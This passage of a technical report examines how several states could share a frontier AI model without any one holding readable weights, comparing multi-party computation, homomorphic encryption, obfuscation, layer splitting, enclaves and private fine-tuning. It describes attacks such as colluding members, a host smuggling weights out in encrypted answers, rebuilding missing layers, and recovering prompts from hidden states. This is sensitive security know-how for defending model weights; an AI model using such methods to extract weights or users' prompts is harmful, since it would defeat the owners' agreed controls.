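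The party that prepares the single-use material, called the dealer, can lower this number. In the example, the dealer knows that a is 4. Any state that sees the published difference of 3 can ask the dealer for a and add the two to get the weight, 7. The dealer and one state are enough to recover the weight, whatever the official quorum. Gupta and colleagues, Yan and colleagues, and Ma and colleagues all assume a trusted dealer. The states could instead create the triples together, but the cryptography needed would take more computing and communication.

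Even so, MPC lets the members run the model for years without creating a readable copy. Six states would have to break the agreement deliberately to get one, whereas under threshold decryption they get one simply by running the model as agreed. If the other members stop cooperating with one state, its share is useless on its own.

The project could also put each state's share inside an enclave. A host that broke one enclave would then get one share instead of the whole model, and a foreign intelligence service would have to break into machines in six countries to recover the model. Six colluding governments could still attack the enclaves in their own buildings, but all six attacks would have to succeed.

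## Running a model under fully homomorphic encryption

Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) lets a computer calculate on encrypted numbers and get an encrypted result. A single data centre could then run the joint project's model without the thousands of exchanges that slow down multi-party computation, and without a chip whose maker everyone has to trust. South Korea would store encrypted weights, run them on encrypted prompts, and need the other members' help to read the answers. Researchers have recently made FHE fast enough to run small language models. But a joint project mainly needs to hide the weights, and almost all of these systems encrypt only the user's prompt and leave the weights readable to the server.

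### Calculating on ciphertexts

Most of these systems use CKKS, a 2017 scheme named after its four inventors, which does approximate arithmetic on fractions. A toy version can use a secret key of 12 and arithmetic modulo 1,000,000. To encrypt the weight 7, the software multiplies it by a scaling factor of 100, which leaves room for decimals, and adds a little random noise, say 1, to get 701. It then picks a random number, 40,321, and subtracts 12 × 40,321 from 701, which leaves 516,849 modulo 1,000,000. The ciphertext is the pair (40,321, 516,849). Anyone with the key can multiply the first number by 12 and add the second to get 701, then divide by 100 to get 7.01. Without the noise, an attacker who knew a few of the encrypted values could solve for the key.

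Encrypting the input 5 in the same way, with noise of −2, might give (71,508, 142,402). The server can now calculate without the key:

- To add the weight and the input, it adds the two pairs and gets (111,829, 659,251), which decrypts to 1,199, or 11.99.
- To multiply the encrypted input by a readable weight of 7, it multiplies both numbers by 7 and gets (500,556, 996,814), which decrypts to 3,486, or 34.86.

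Multiplying two ciphertexts is harder. Decrypting them with the key, 12, would compute 516,849 + 12 × 40,321 and 142,402 + 12 × 71,508. The product of these sums has a part without the key, a part to multiply by 12 and a part to multiply by 12². The server can compute all three parts, then use a published encryption of the key's square to reduce them to the usual two. The result decrypts to about 701 × 498, or 349,098. Both factors were scaled by 100, so this represents 34.91.

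The server then divides the ciphertext by 100 to restore the scale, which leaves about 3,491 but also shrinks the modulus from 1,000,000 to 10,000. Multiplying by another 5 would give about 1.7 million, far too large for the new modulus, so the toy ciphertext allows only one multiplication. Real ciphertexts start with a much larger modulus. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026), a system for generating text under encryption, allows 13 multiplications in a row.

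The server then has to restore the modulus, a step called bootstrapping. It first treats the used-up ciphertext as if it had a large modulus. In the toy example, decryption would then give 3,491 plus some unknown multiple of 10,000. The server removes this multiple with another calculation on the ciphertext, without learning the number or the key. In Yu and colleagues' system, bootstrapping takes 15 multiplications and more than half of the running time on a GPU.

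A real ciphertext contains two polynomials with 65,536 coefficients each, instead of two numbers, and holds up to 32,768 values in separate slots. One addition or multiplication acts on every slot at once. To combine values from different slots, the server rotates them. For example, adding (1, 2, 3, 4) to itself rotated by two places gives (4, 6, 4, 6). Adding that result to itself rotated by one place gives the total, 10, in every slot.

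Rotations are slow, so much of the engineering is packing numbers in an order that needs few rotations. For one matrix product in a model of width 4,096, Yu and colleagues cut the rotations from 252 to 52.

### Replacing functions with polynomials

CKKS can only add and multiply, so it can evaluate polynomials but not exponentials, divisions or square roots. Engineers replace each of these with a polynomial that approximates it over a limited range. For instance, 1 + x + x²/2 approximates the exponential of x well near zero. At x = 0.1 it gives 1.105, which is correct to three decimals, but at x = −4 it gives 5 instead of 0.018.

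Approximating a function over a wider range of inputs takes a polynomial of higher degree, which requires more multiplications and often more bootstrapping. Language models need a wide range because a few of their intermediate values are far larger than the rest. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML*, reduced these outliers by putting fixed extra tokens before the prompt and by rotating the model's internal coordinates so that one large value became many moderate ones. Neither change requires retraining.

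The loss of accuracy seems small for models of this size. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested their system, THEMIS, by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). Polynomial approximations raised perplexity from 12.67 to 12.79. It stayed at 12.79 when they allowed much larger errors in one activation function, which cut the total degree of its polynomials from 2,048 to 736. But the test covered only about 1,000 tokens and ran the polynomials on unencrypted data. The paper gives no perplexity for the encrypted run, although three encrypted runs on one prompt did produce the expected next token. Yu and colleagues found that their approximations did not change perplexity.

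These ranges come from sample texts. Fan and colleagues widen them by a factor of 1.2 for safety, but an unusual prompt could still produce a value outside them. The server couldn't detect this because it can't read the values.

### What the recent systems measured

Some systems report the time to process the prompt, which also gives the first token of the answer, and others the time for each later token:

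| Study | Model | Hardware | Input | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 8 RTX 4090 | 4,096 tokens, last 128 encrypted | 85 s for the prompt, 33 s per later token |
| Yu and colleagues (Cachemir) | Llama-3-8B | 1 A100 | 64-token prompt, 512 tokens in all | 97 s per later token |
| Fan and colleagues (THEMIS) | Llama-3-8B | 1 H100 | 128 encrypted tokens | 366 s for the prompt |

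Yu and colleagues timed the parts of the model separately and added up the times, while Fan and colleagues ran all 32 layers in sequence. An older packing method took 1,652 seconds on the same hardware, largely because it repeatedly converted the same weights into polynomials.

*TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents software that automatically divides the work among several GPUs. The software processed 128 encrypted tokens with Llama-3-8B in 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight. Eight GPUs were only 3.7 times as fast as one, partly because many bootstrapping steps can't start until earlier ones finish.

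In *ENSI*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed the model to suit the encryption. They used BitNet, a type of model whose weights are all −1, 0 or 1, so the server can replace multiplication by a weight with addition or subtraction. On a CPU, this made matrix multiplication 5.8 to 8.1 times as fast as in an earlier system. They also replaced softmax with the simpler sigmoid function, which made that step 2.2 to 2.6 times as fast. Their main results are for individual steps like these, not for producing a complete answer.

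The fastest of these systems is Bel-0, which the Belgian company Belfort released on 30 November 2026. It runs Llama 3.1 8B at two tokens per second, according to *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer* (De Poorter, 2026). *Bel-0 Runs an AI Chatbot on Data It Never Decrypts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Bel-0 uses eight B200 GPUs and chooses each next token under encryption, so nobody has to decrypt anything until the answer is complete.

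Le Fil IA's *Belfort Labs dévoile Bel-0, un prototype de chatbot chiffré* (2026), a summary of a report in WIRED, puts Bel-0's running cost at over 600 times that of an ordinary model. It also notes that the demonstration keeps a single key on Belfort's server, which would let the company decrypt the conversations. De Poorter describes a service in which only the user holds the key.

### Encrypting the weights as well

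In all these systems, the server can read the weights. Fan and colleagues explicitly exclude protecting them. Yu and colleagues aim to keep the weights secret from the user but not from the server, and *Fiona* (2026), another recent design, works the same way. If South Korea ran the joint model this way, it would have a plaintext copy.

A small public project, *fhe-llm-demo*, keeps the weights encrypted on the server. Its model has a width of 16 and a vocabulary of 65 tokens, and answers 20 questions that it has memorised. The project shows that the idea works, but gives little indication of how much computation a real model would need.

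Encrypting the weights turns every product of a weight and an input into a product of two ciphertexts. In the toy example, a readable weight took two multiplications, while an encrypted one took four and a conversion back to two parts. According to *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026), multiplying two ciphertexts has substantially higher overhead than multiplying a ciphertext by a readable value, and the conversion and rescaling often dominate the computation.

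Some shortcuts also stop working when the weights are encrypted. The server in He and colleagues' method subtracts, skips or adds depending on whether a weight is −1, 0 or 1, so it must be able to read the weights. Park and colleagues save time by processing the public part of a prompt without encryption, but with encrypted weights even a public prompt gives encrypted results from the first layer onwards.

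Storage grows by around a factor of 100. With Yu and colleagues' settings, a ciphertext with four multiplications left has a modulus of 217 bits. It has four coefficients for every value it holds, so each weight takes up 4 × 217 bits, or about 108 bytes. The illustrative model would grow from 1 terabyte to 108 and need about 600 B200 GPUs just to hold it, instead of six. This assumes that the software fills every slot and stores each weight only once. (Readable weights also grow when the software converts them into polynomials, but about half as much. Yu and colleagues report hundreds of gigabytes for Llama-3-8B, which fits the estimate.)

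The encryption would also have to stay secure for as long as the weights are worth stealing. CKKS and ML-KEM both rely on lattice problems, but CKKS would use 65,536 dimensions, while the smallest version of ML-KEM uses 512. Ryan's reassurance about Anthropic's quantum attack was based on the smaller sizes in the standards, so the project would need to assess separately whether the attack matters for CKKS.

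### A rough estimate for a frontier model

Bel-0 takes half a second per token with 8 billion weights, and the illustrative model has 125 times as many. Encryption hides which experts the routing step selects, so the server has to run all of them. If the time grows in proportion to the number of weights, each token would take about a minute and a 500-token answer nearly nine hours.

This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. It may be too high because bootstrapping depends more on the number of layers than on the number of weights, and the illustrative model has only about three times as many layers. It may be too low because it ignores the computation that encrypting the weights adds. It also assumes eight GPUs, which couldn't hold the model. A larger cluster would have more computing power but spend more time moving data between machines.

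A minute per token would still be faster than the 12 minutes estimated for multi-party computation across continents. But at 600 times the usual GPU time per token, the fleet of 27,500 GPUs would serve about as many users as 46 GPUs could without FHE, whereas enclaves reduce its throughput by around 3 per cent. FHE might therefore suit a few very sensitive questions, but not everyday use.

### Chips built for FHE

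Intel has built a chip called Heracles for computing under fully homomorphic encryption. The chip performs seven basic operations 1,074 to 5,547 times as fast as a 24-core Intel server processor, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Heracles chip computes fully-encrypted data without decrypting it*. In a live demonstration, it answered an encrypted query about a ballot in 14 microseconds, while the server processor took 15 milliseconds, according to daily.dev.

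These comparisons with a CPU overstate the chip's practical advantage, because people who run encrypted language models already use GPUs. Yu and colleagues' GPU version was 158 times as fast as their CPU version. If the same ratio applied to Heracles, it would be about 7 to 35 times as fast as a GPU, though the processors and operations differ. Heracles also has only 48 gigabytes of memory, which is too little to hold even Llama-3-8B in polynomial form. Its published results cover basic operations and a database query, not a language model.

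Other work is further from this use. *YATA* (Matsuoka and Sato, 2026) describes a working chip for TFHE, a different encryption scheme. *WHET* (2026) proposes an architecture for CKKS that would bootstrap in under a millisecond and run 12 to 15 times as fast as a B200 GPU. If the whole model sped up that much, the estimate of a minute per token would fall to four or five seconds. But WHET's benchmarks include sorting and a small image classifier, which need far less memory than a frontier model.

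### A quorum for every answer

The server can only compute on ciphertexts encrypted under the same key, so users would have to encrypt their prompts under the project's public key, and the answers would be encrypted under it too. If one state held the private key, it could decrypt the weights at any time. Threshold FHE instead divides the private key among the members.

Suppose Japan holds 5 and Germany holds 7, which add up to the toy key, 12. To decrypt the earlier sum, (111,829, 659,251), Japan multiplies the first number by 5 and gets 559,145. Germany multiplies the same number by 7 and gets 782,803. Adding both results to 659,251 gives 2,001,199, which leaves 1,199, or 11.99. Anyone could divide Japan's result by 111,829 and find its share, so in practice each member adds noise before sending its result. If the key were split into Shamir's shares instead of this simple sum, any six of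 the nine members could decrypt an answer.

The members can jointly convert each encrypted answer into a ciphertext under the user's own key, without reading the answer. They must do this separately for each answer, because a permanent conversion key would also work on the weights and let the user decrypt them.

Running the model under encryption gives the members control over future use. South Korea could keep and run the encrypted weights for ever, but it couldn't read another answer if four members refused to help. Unlike an enclave lease, this control doesn't depend on a chip or a clock in the host's building. The members would exchange data only once per answer, sending less than a megabyte each. But their key shares would have to be online whenever anyone used the model, which gives hackers more opportunity to steal them.

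The answers and the weights are encrypted under the same key, so the quorum that decrypts answers could also decrypt the weights. Six colluding members could therefore produce a plaintext copy of the weights, as in multi-party computation. The shared key also means the project can't require six members to decrypt an answer but all nine to decrypt the weights.

A dishonest host could also get the weights without colluding, by sending the members encrypted weights and calling them an answer. Ciphertexts look random, so the members couldn't tell the difference. A 500-token answer leaves over 32,000 slots free, which the host could fill with weights. If the host handled a million answers a day for its own users, it could extract all trillion weights in about a month.

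The members can catch a cheating host by repeating its work. The server's FHE calculations involve no secrets, so another member with the same ciphertexts can rerun them and compare the results bit for bit. Checking every answer would double an already enormous amount of computation, but checking a random 1 per cent would almost certainly catch a host that cheated in thousands of answers.

### Program obfuscation

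The quorum can decrypt the weights because it has to be able to decrypt the model's answers. Program obfuscation would avoid this by rewriting the model as a program that runs without a key. The program would take an ordinary prompt and return an ordinary answer, but its code would reveal nothing useful about the weights.

Cryptographers proved in 2001 that no method can hide the contents of every program perfectly. In 2020, Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to build a weaker form of protection, called indistinguishability obfuscation, from well-studied assumptions. If two programs have the same size and behaviour, it prevents anyone from telling which one was obfuscated. That doesn't guarantee that a model's weights stay hidden, and the known constructions are far too slow for a language model.

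Even perfect obfuscation wouldn't let the other members revoke South Korea's use of the model. South Korea could copy the obfuscated program as easily as a plaintext file, and every copy would keep working indefinitely. An expiry date in the program wouldn't help, because South Korea could set the computer's clock back. Hiding the weights would still make the model harder to modify.

In principle, the project could get both properties by obfuscating a program that answers only prompts that six members have signed. The members could then stop future use by refusing to sign, and even all nine together couldn't extract the weights, provided the company that trained the model had deleted its copy. They would still have to sign every prompt, and South Korea could reuse an old signature, but only for the same prompt.

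## Dividing the layers of a model among states

Across continents, the illustrative model would produce about one token every 12 minutes on secret shares, and perhaps one a minute under FHE. States could run it far faster if they divided its layers among themselves. Each state would hold some of the layers in plaintext, run them on its own machines and send the result to the state with the next layers. No state would have the whole model, and all of them would have to take part in every answer. This method, called model splitting, needs hardly any extra computation, but it protects the model only to the extent that the missing layers are hard to replace.

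### A model spread over three countries

Suppose Japan holds layers 1 to 33, Canada holds 34 to 66 and Germany holds 67 to 100. Each state has about a third of a terabyte of weights, which fits on two of the B200 GPUs from the enclave tests. For each token, Japan runs its layers and sends Canada a list of 16,384 numbers, or about 32 kilobytes at two bytes per number. Canada sends a list of the same size to Germany, which picks the next token and sends it back to Japan.

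Each token therefore requires three hops between countries. If a hop takes 40 milliseconds, half the intercontinental round trip in the MPC estimate, the three take 120 milliseconds. That allows about eight tokens a second for one conversation, or slightly fewer once the chips' computing time is included. A 500-token answer takes about a minute, compared with more than four days under MPC.

Petals, a system that runs models over the internet on computers that different people contribute, has come close to this speed. It reached up to six tokens a second with a 70-billion-weight model, according to *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026).

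The traffic is also light. A 1,024-token prompt requires sending 34 megabytes per hop, which takes 27 milliseconds at 10 gigabits per second, while MPC would exchange over a terabyte. The states can keep their chips busy by handling several groups of conversations at once, so Japan starts on one group while Canada works on another. This takes extra memory, but the fleet can then serve about as many users as usual. The delay matters more for an AI agent that must write 100,000 tokens to finish a task, since the hops alone would take over three hours.

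### The model completion problem

Martic, Leike and colleagues introduced this way of sharing control in *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (2018). In their example, Alice holds a network's first layer and Bob holds the rest, so both must take part to train or use it. Splitting has no cryptographic guarantee, so they asked how much training Bob would need to do before he could use the network without Alice.

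Martic and colleagues called this the model completion problem. The attacker has all the training data and every weight except those in the missing part, and wants to restore the original performance. They measure the difficulty as the amount of retraining needed with the fastest available method, divided by the amount of training originally needed to reach the same performance. A score of 0 means that replacing the missing part takes no training, and a score of 1 means that it takes as much as training the whole model from scratch.

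In each experiment, they trained a network, reset one part to random numbers and trained it again. AlexNet and ResNet50 classify images. The other three networks use reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial and error: A3C and Rainbow play Atari games, and IMPALA acts in simulated environments. The table shows the cost of full recovery with the fastest method they tried:

| Network | Part reset | Share of original training cost |
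|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Any one of seven layers | 39–44% |
| ResNet50 | Any one of seven parts | 34–36% |
| A3C | First layer | 66% |
| A3C | Output that estimates future score | 11% |
| Rainbow, without saved records of play | Any one of three layers | 70–71% |
| Rainbow, with saved records | Any one of three layers | 39–52% |
| IMPALA | Any one of five parts | 39–51% |

The number of missing weights made little difference to how much retraining was needed. A3C's first layer contains under 1 per cent of the network's weights, yet replacing it took twice as much training as replacing a later layer with 93 per cent of them. With the retraining method that usually worked best, the first layer took even more, at 92 per cent of the original training. Martic and colleagues suggest that this is because every later layer builds on the first one's output.

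In the Rainbow results, records of the trained agent's play made a missing layer much easier to replace. This suggests a risk for a joint project, because a state that has used a shared model for a year could have saved millions of the model's answers.

An attacker might also settle for partial recovery. ResNet50 regained 90 per cent of its original progress with only 2 to 15 per cent of the training it had first needed to reach that point. Martic and colleagues tried at most four retraining methods and expect that much faster ones exist.

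### Missing layers in language models

The 2018 networks were tiny by current standards, and none was a language model. Most of the newer evidence comes from research on pruning, in which engineers delete layers to make a language model smaller and then repair the damage. Deleting a layer is possible because each layer adds its result to the numbers it receives instead of replacing them. When a layer is missing, the next one still receives numbers close to those it would have received otherwise.

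Yun, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Ghosted Layers*, removed 7 of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Its average score on nine multiple-choice tests fell from 67.8 to 42.6 per cent; guessing would score about 36. When they replaced the missing layers with a single matrix, the score rose to 60.0. With 11 layers missing, about the share Canada holds in the example, the repaired model scored 53.9.

The repair needed no training. Yun and colleagues ran sample text through the intact model, recorded the numbers going into and coming out of the block, and calculated the matrix that best turned the inputs into the outputs. Japan and Germany would see these numbers in normal operation, so they could save them while Canada was still cooperating and prepare a patch in case Canada stopped.

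Multiple-choice tests overstate how well such repairs work. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed a quarter of a Llama model's layers and retrained the rest on answers from the intact model. The pruned model kept about 90 per cent of the original performance on multiple-choice tests, but only 63 per cent on tasks that required it to write out an answer. Even when they retrained it specifically on school maths problems, it solved 51.5 per cent of them, compared with 79.3 per cent for the intact model. They also tested a model that had lost half its layers and that its developers had then retrained on about 94 billion tokens. It kept about half of its original maths score.

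Shrestha and colleagues don't conclude that recovery is impossible. They worked mainly with a single GPU, and their pruned models stayed shallower than the originals, whereas a state could train full-size replacement layers. But pruning researchers usually remove the layers that matter least, while an attacker has to replace whichever layers the other states hold. This disadvantage may be small when few layers are missing. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) reports that two ways of choosing which layers to remove gave similar results after retraining when a quarter of the layers was missing, but not when half was.

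Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *All is Not Lost*, studied how to continue training a model when a computer fails and the block of layers it holds is lost. Their software replaced each lost block with one of the same size, made from a weighted average of the neighbouring blocks, and continued training. A model with 1.5 billion weights reached a perplexity of 17.6 despite repeated failures, compared with 16.1 without any. The method doesn't work for the first or last block, or when two neighbouring blocks are lost together.

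The early layers seem especially hard to replace in language models too. In *Scalpel and Brush* (2026), an AI agent removed one layer from a model with about 1.6 billion weights and repaired the model with little loss. It couldn't do the same after removing two layers, and it concluded in every run that the first two must stay. A project that trusts some members less than others should therefore not give those members the early layers.

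### Parts that stop fitting together

A spy could steal Japan's layers one year and Canada's the next. Long and colleagues designed a defence that resembles refreshing Shamir's shares. Suppose Japan's last layer sends Canada the number 10. The two states agree on a random factor, say 2, and adjust their weights so that Japan's layers produce 20 and Canada's divide by 2. Later they apply another factor of 5, so Japan's layers produce 100 and Canada's divide by 10. Neither change affects the model's answers, but a spy who stole Japan's layers before the second change and Canada's after it would get 2 instead of 10.

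The real system uses random matrices instead of single numbers. Changing the matrices every 30 seconds on a model with about 1 billion weights added about 3 per cent to the running time, 0.1 per cent to the traffic and 10 per cent to GPU memory. When Long and colleagues joined layers from different times, repairing the model took at least 60 per cent of the computation needed to train it from scratch. They simulated the system on a single machine and assumed that most participants were honest. The method doesn't stop states from pooling their current layers, which always fit together.

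### What each state can read

Splitting the layers also exposes users' questions. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that different prompts almost surely produce different intermediate numbers. It gives a method for recovering the exact text from those numbers by trying possible tokens one position at a time until the numbers match. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) replaces this trial and error with a gradual search.

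Both methods need the weights of the earlier layers, which Canada doesn't have. But Canada could send its own prompts through the model, save the numbers it receives and train software to translate them back into text. Those numbers hold plenty of information about the prompt. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) tested an attack on Qwen3-8B that recovered prompts almost perfectly from the numbers at layers 1, 5 and 10 when no defence was in place. Members should assume that every state in the chain can read what their users ask.

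### Keeping only some layers in an enclave

A supplier can also divide a model within one machine by putting a few layers in an enclave and leaving the rest in plaintext on ordinary chips. Engineers developed this method mainly for phones and other small devices, where running the whole model in an enclave can make it about 50 times slower. *Amulet* (2025) lists some designs that protect the first, middle or last layers, and others that protect only the nonlinear steps.

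*No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong et al., 2023) tested five such designs against an attacker who could see the exposed part, ask the model a limited number of questions and start from a similar public model. The attacker's copies were 3.76 to 3.92 times as accurate as copies made from the model's answers alone. When every weight was exposed, the copies were 4.24 times as accurate. The exposed parts therefore gave the attacker 85 to 90 per cent of the gain in accuracy that came from seeing the whole model.

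Zhang and colleagues attribute this to choosing the secret layers after training, when private information has already spread through the whole network. They propose adding small private pieces to a public model, training only those pieces, and keeping them all in the enclave. This method suits a company that adapts a public model, but not a joint project that wants to keep the entire model secret.

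Results for language models are more mixed. In *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment*, hiding only the last layer failed because an attacker could train a working replacement from the model's answers. Hiding one early layer instead gave better protection. *Archilles’ Heel in Semi-open LLMs* (2024) offers a theoretical explanation, which is that errors in rebuilding the early layers usually ruin the copy, while errors in later layers do limited damage. In *Enhancing the Resilience of LLMs Against Grey-Box Extractions*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) found that hiding one well-chosen layer of Llama2-7B protected it about as well as hiding all 32. Their finding applies only to the attacks they tested, and a state could probably do much more retraining.

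Some designs also disguise the exposed layers. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* that several leading designs of this kind share a weakness that lets an attacker build a close copy of the model. *SLIP* (2024) instead splits the most important matrices and keeps the sensitive part on a protected machine. Its security depends on the hypothesis that every language model has a safe split.

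A data centre has little reason to accept these risks. As *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) points out, newer GPUs can protect an entire large model, and the best tests found an overhead of around 3 per cent. As with secret shares, enclaves would be more useful as an addition to splitting the model between states, because a host that broke into its own enclave would get only a third of the model.

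### Vetoes, copies and collusion

Model splitting gives every member a veto. If Canada switches off its machines, Japan and Germany can't produce another answer with the original model. But this also makes the service fragile. If nine states each held a ninth of the layers and each was unavailable 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the model would be down almost 9 per cent of the time.

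The veto is also weakest against the states with the most computing power, because they can most easily replace a missing part. The United States has by far the most, and it is the member the Forethought plan is most meant to restrain. Smaller states would find it much harder to replace the American layers.

The project can't take back a part that it has handed out. Canada's layers are an ordinary file on Canadian disks, and Canada would keep them if the others expelled it. The states could also collude easily. Each could send its third of the model to a partner in under five minutes at 10 gigabits per second, and the three parts together make a complete plaintext copy.

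To let any six of nine states run the model while ensuring that any five lack part of it, the project would have to give several states the same layers. The arithmetic is the same as for the padlocks in Shamir's puzzle. The project would cut the model into 126 parts, one for each possible group of five states, and give each part to the four states outside that group. Each state would then hold 56 parts, or 44 per cent of the model.

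Any five states would lack exactly one part, which is less than 1 per cent of the weights and slightly smaller than a single layer. They could probably patch this gap with little compute, unless it fell in the earliest layers. Five holders of Shamir's shares, by contrast, would know nothing about the weights and would have to train a model from scratch.

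## Customising a shared model without seeing its weights

Protected hardware and cryptography let a state ask a model questions without holding its weights. Many states would also want to change how the model answers. A tax office needs it to apply national law, a school system needs it to write well in the local language, and an army may want it to work with classified manuals. Engineers often make such changes by training the model further, which requires the weights.

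Governments already ask for customised models. Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026), in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, report concerns about models that are trained on foreign data, reflect foreign values and often perform worse in local languages. OpenAI's programme for governments lets them adapt its models to local needs, sometimes with local data, but does not let them inspect or modify the underlying systems. Companies also see a market, and Gordon (2026), in *‘Sovereign AI’ is really about having a choice*, describes efforts to build models in languages other than English and Mandarin.

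The simplest way to customise a model is retrieval, which leaves the weights unchanged. Software searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant ones to the prompt. This works with any model a state can use, but it isn't always enough. *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of C3 AI, a software company whose programming system does not appear in public training data. With retrieval alone, the pass rate on its coding tests was 11 per cent. Agents and tools raised the rate to about 60 per cent for leading models, but each response took roughly two minutes.

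### Full fine-tuning and adapters

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new examples. For each example, software compares the model's output with the desired one and calculates the gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would affect the error. It then adjusts the weights slightly and moves on to the next examples.

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. Adam, a common training method, also stores two running averages per weight. At four bytes each, the averages take up 8 terabytes for the illustrative model, enough to fill the memory of 44 B200 GPUs. Fine-tuning produces a new one-terabyte file in which the recipient's changes can't be separated from the supplier's original weights.

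Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to some of the matrices. This addition, the adapter, is the product of a tall, narrow matrix and a short, wide one. For example, multiplying a column of 1, 2 and 3 by a row of 4, 0 and 5 gives a full three-by-three matrix:

- 4, 0, 5
- 8, 0, 10
- 12, 0, 15

Six numbers determine all nine entries, but every row is a multiple of the same row. An adapter of rank 16 sums 16 such products, so it can make more varied changes.

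The saving grows with the size of the matrix. A matrix of 16,384 by 16,384 has about 268 million entries. A rank-16 adapter for it needs 16 × (16,384 + 16,384), or about 524,000 numbers, which is 1/512 as many. If the illustrative model has four attention matrices of this size in each of its 100 layers, adapters for all of them contain 210 million numbers and take up 420 megabytes at two bytes per number. Nine states could therefore share one base model and each load its own adapter.

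Adapters can greatly improve a model's performance on a narrow task. In *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, Li, Ma and Yan (2026) trained rank-16 adapters to extract booking details from conversations about hotels and restaurants. With a model of 8 billion weights, the share of fully correct records rose by about 49 percentage points to 66 per cent. But Lorica reports that simple LoRA training at Thomson Reuters made commercial models better at the target tasks and worse at others. Thomson Reuters now trains an open-weight model much more extensively on its own data. A state that wants to teach a model a whole legal system might also find a small adapter too limited.

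The main ways to train an adapter differ in who can read what:

| Method | Base weights | Training data | Finished adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's hosted service | Supplier | Supplier and recipient | Supplier |
| Enclave | Supplier | Recipient | Depends on the approved program |
| Offsite tuning | Supplier; recipient gets some layers and a compressed copy of the rest | Recipient | Supplier and recipient |
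| MPC, as tested | Everyone | Recipient | Supplier |
| FHE, as tested | Everyone | Recipient | Recipient |

### The supplier's fine-tuning service

Suppose Japan wants to adapt the model to its administrative law. With a hosted service, Japan uploads its examples, and the supplier trains the adapter and runs the customised model. This is convenient and keeps the base weights secret from Japan, but the supplier can read Japan's data. Few states would upload classified documents to such a service.

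A provider can also withdraw its fine-tuning service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company closed its self-service fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026, and existing customers can't start new training jobs from 6 January 2027. In the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a customer complains that the choice of models was already narrow, with only GPT-4.1 variants for ordinary fine-tuning and o4-mini for reinforcement learning.

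Japan would also have to trust the supplier to do the training properly. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to check. During training, the supplier saves the numbers that pass between groups of layers, along with the weights every few steps, and sends the customer hashes of these records. The customer later picks random pieces of the calculation. An enclave on the supplier's side repeats only those pieces and reports whether the results match, so the customer never sees the weights.

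This record-keeping made training 18 to 36 per cent slower for a model with 8 billion weights and 11 to 28 per cent slower for one with 14 billion. The enclave needs to hold only one piece at a time. If the supplier secretly skipped half of the training steps, checking 5 per cent of the pieces would catch it 99.3 per cent of the time. Smaller tampering is harder to catch. If the supplier altered a tenth of the weights at a single step, checking half of the pieces would catch it only 50 to 75 per cent of the time, depending on their size. Checking every piece would catch this tampering too, but the supplier would still see all of Japan's data.

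### Training inside an enclave

An enclave can hide the data as well. The supplier and Japan each check the attestation, then the supplier sends the keys to the encrypted weights and Japan sends the keys to the encrypted data. An approved program trains the adapter in protected memory and encrypts it for whichever party they agreed on. The arithmetic is the same as in ordinary training, so the adapter should be just as accurate. Training on eight GPUs is about 10 to 13 per cent slower.

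Adapter training also suits the available hardware. An eight-GPU server that holds the illustrative model has about 460 gigabytes left for the adapter and intermediate results. Full fine-tuning needs several servers or a larger protected machine, and it produces another terabyte of weights that must stay encrypted.

Japan could safely receive the adapter in readable form if the training program does only what it is meant to do. At 420 megabytes, the adapter is about 0.04 per cent of the size of the one-terabyte base weights. A program designed to leak the weights could hide pieces of them in the adapter, but leaking them all would take about 2,400 adapters. The members could limit how many adapters each state may export, and should review the program anyway.

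Li and colleagues tested the next step, running a private adapter for a client who must not see it. The adapter's owner checked an Intel enclave before sending it the decryption key, and the client checked the same enclave before sending prompts. For models with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion weights, the enclave's answers were identical to those from an unprotected program on the same machine. When an automatic update altered three entries in the server's boot menu, the verifier refused to release the key.

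This test ran on a processor without a GPU, so the largest model was slow. In a separate comparison, that model produced about 2 tokens a second on the protected processor and 72 on a protected GPU. The base models were public, and Li and colleagues had trained the adapters on an ordinary workstation. The experiment is therefore more direct evidence for using secret adapters than for training them on a secret model.

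Japan could also keep control of the adapter while someone else runs the base model. *Trustworthy and Controllable Professional Knowledge Utilization in Large Language Models* (Cai, An and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which each data owner keeps its adapter in its own enclave and can withdraw the adapter by destroying the enclave. The main model runs on an ordinary GPU and calls the enclave when it needs the adapter. Accuracy matched full fine-tuning on two small models, GPT-2 Large and Llama-3.2-1B. But the data owners trained their adapters locally, using a base model whose weights they could read. If those weights were secret, the training and the GPU would also need protection.

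### Offsite tuning

*Offsite-Tuning* (2023) avoids enclaves by giving the recipient a reduced copy of the model. As *PEMA* (2023) explains, the supplier compresses the model to a third of its size and sends this smaller version, called an emulator, with exact copies of several layers from the beginning and end of the original. Japan trains only those outer layers, using the emulator to estimate the gradients. It then returns them, and the supplier puts them back into the full model. (Adapters here are whole layers rather than LoRA's small additions.)

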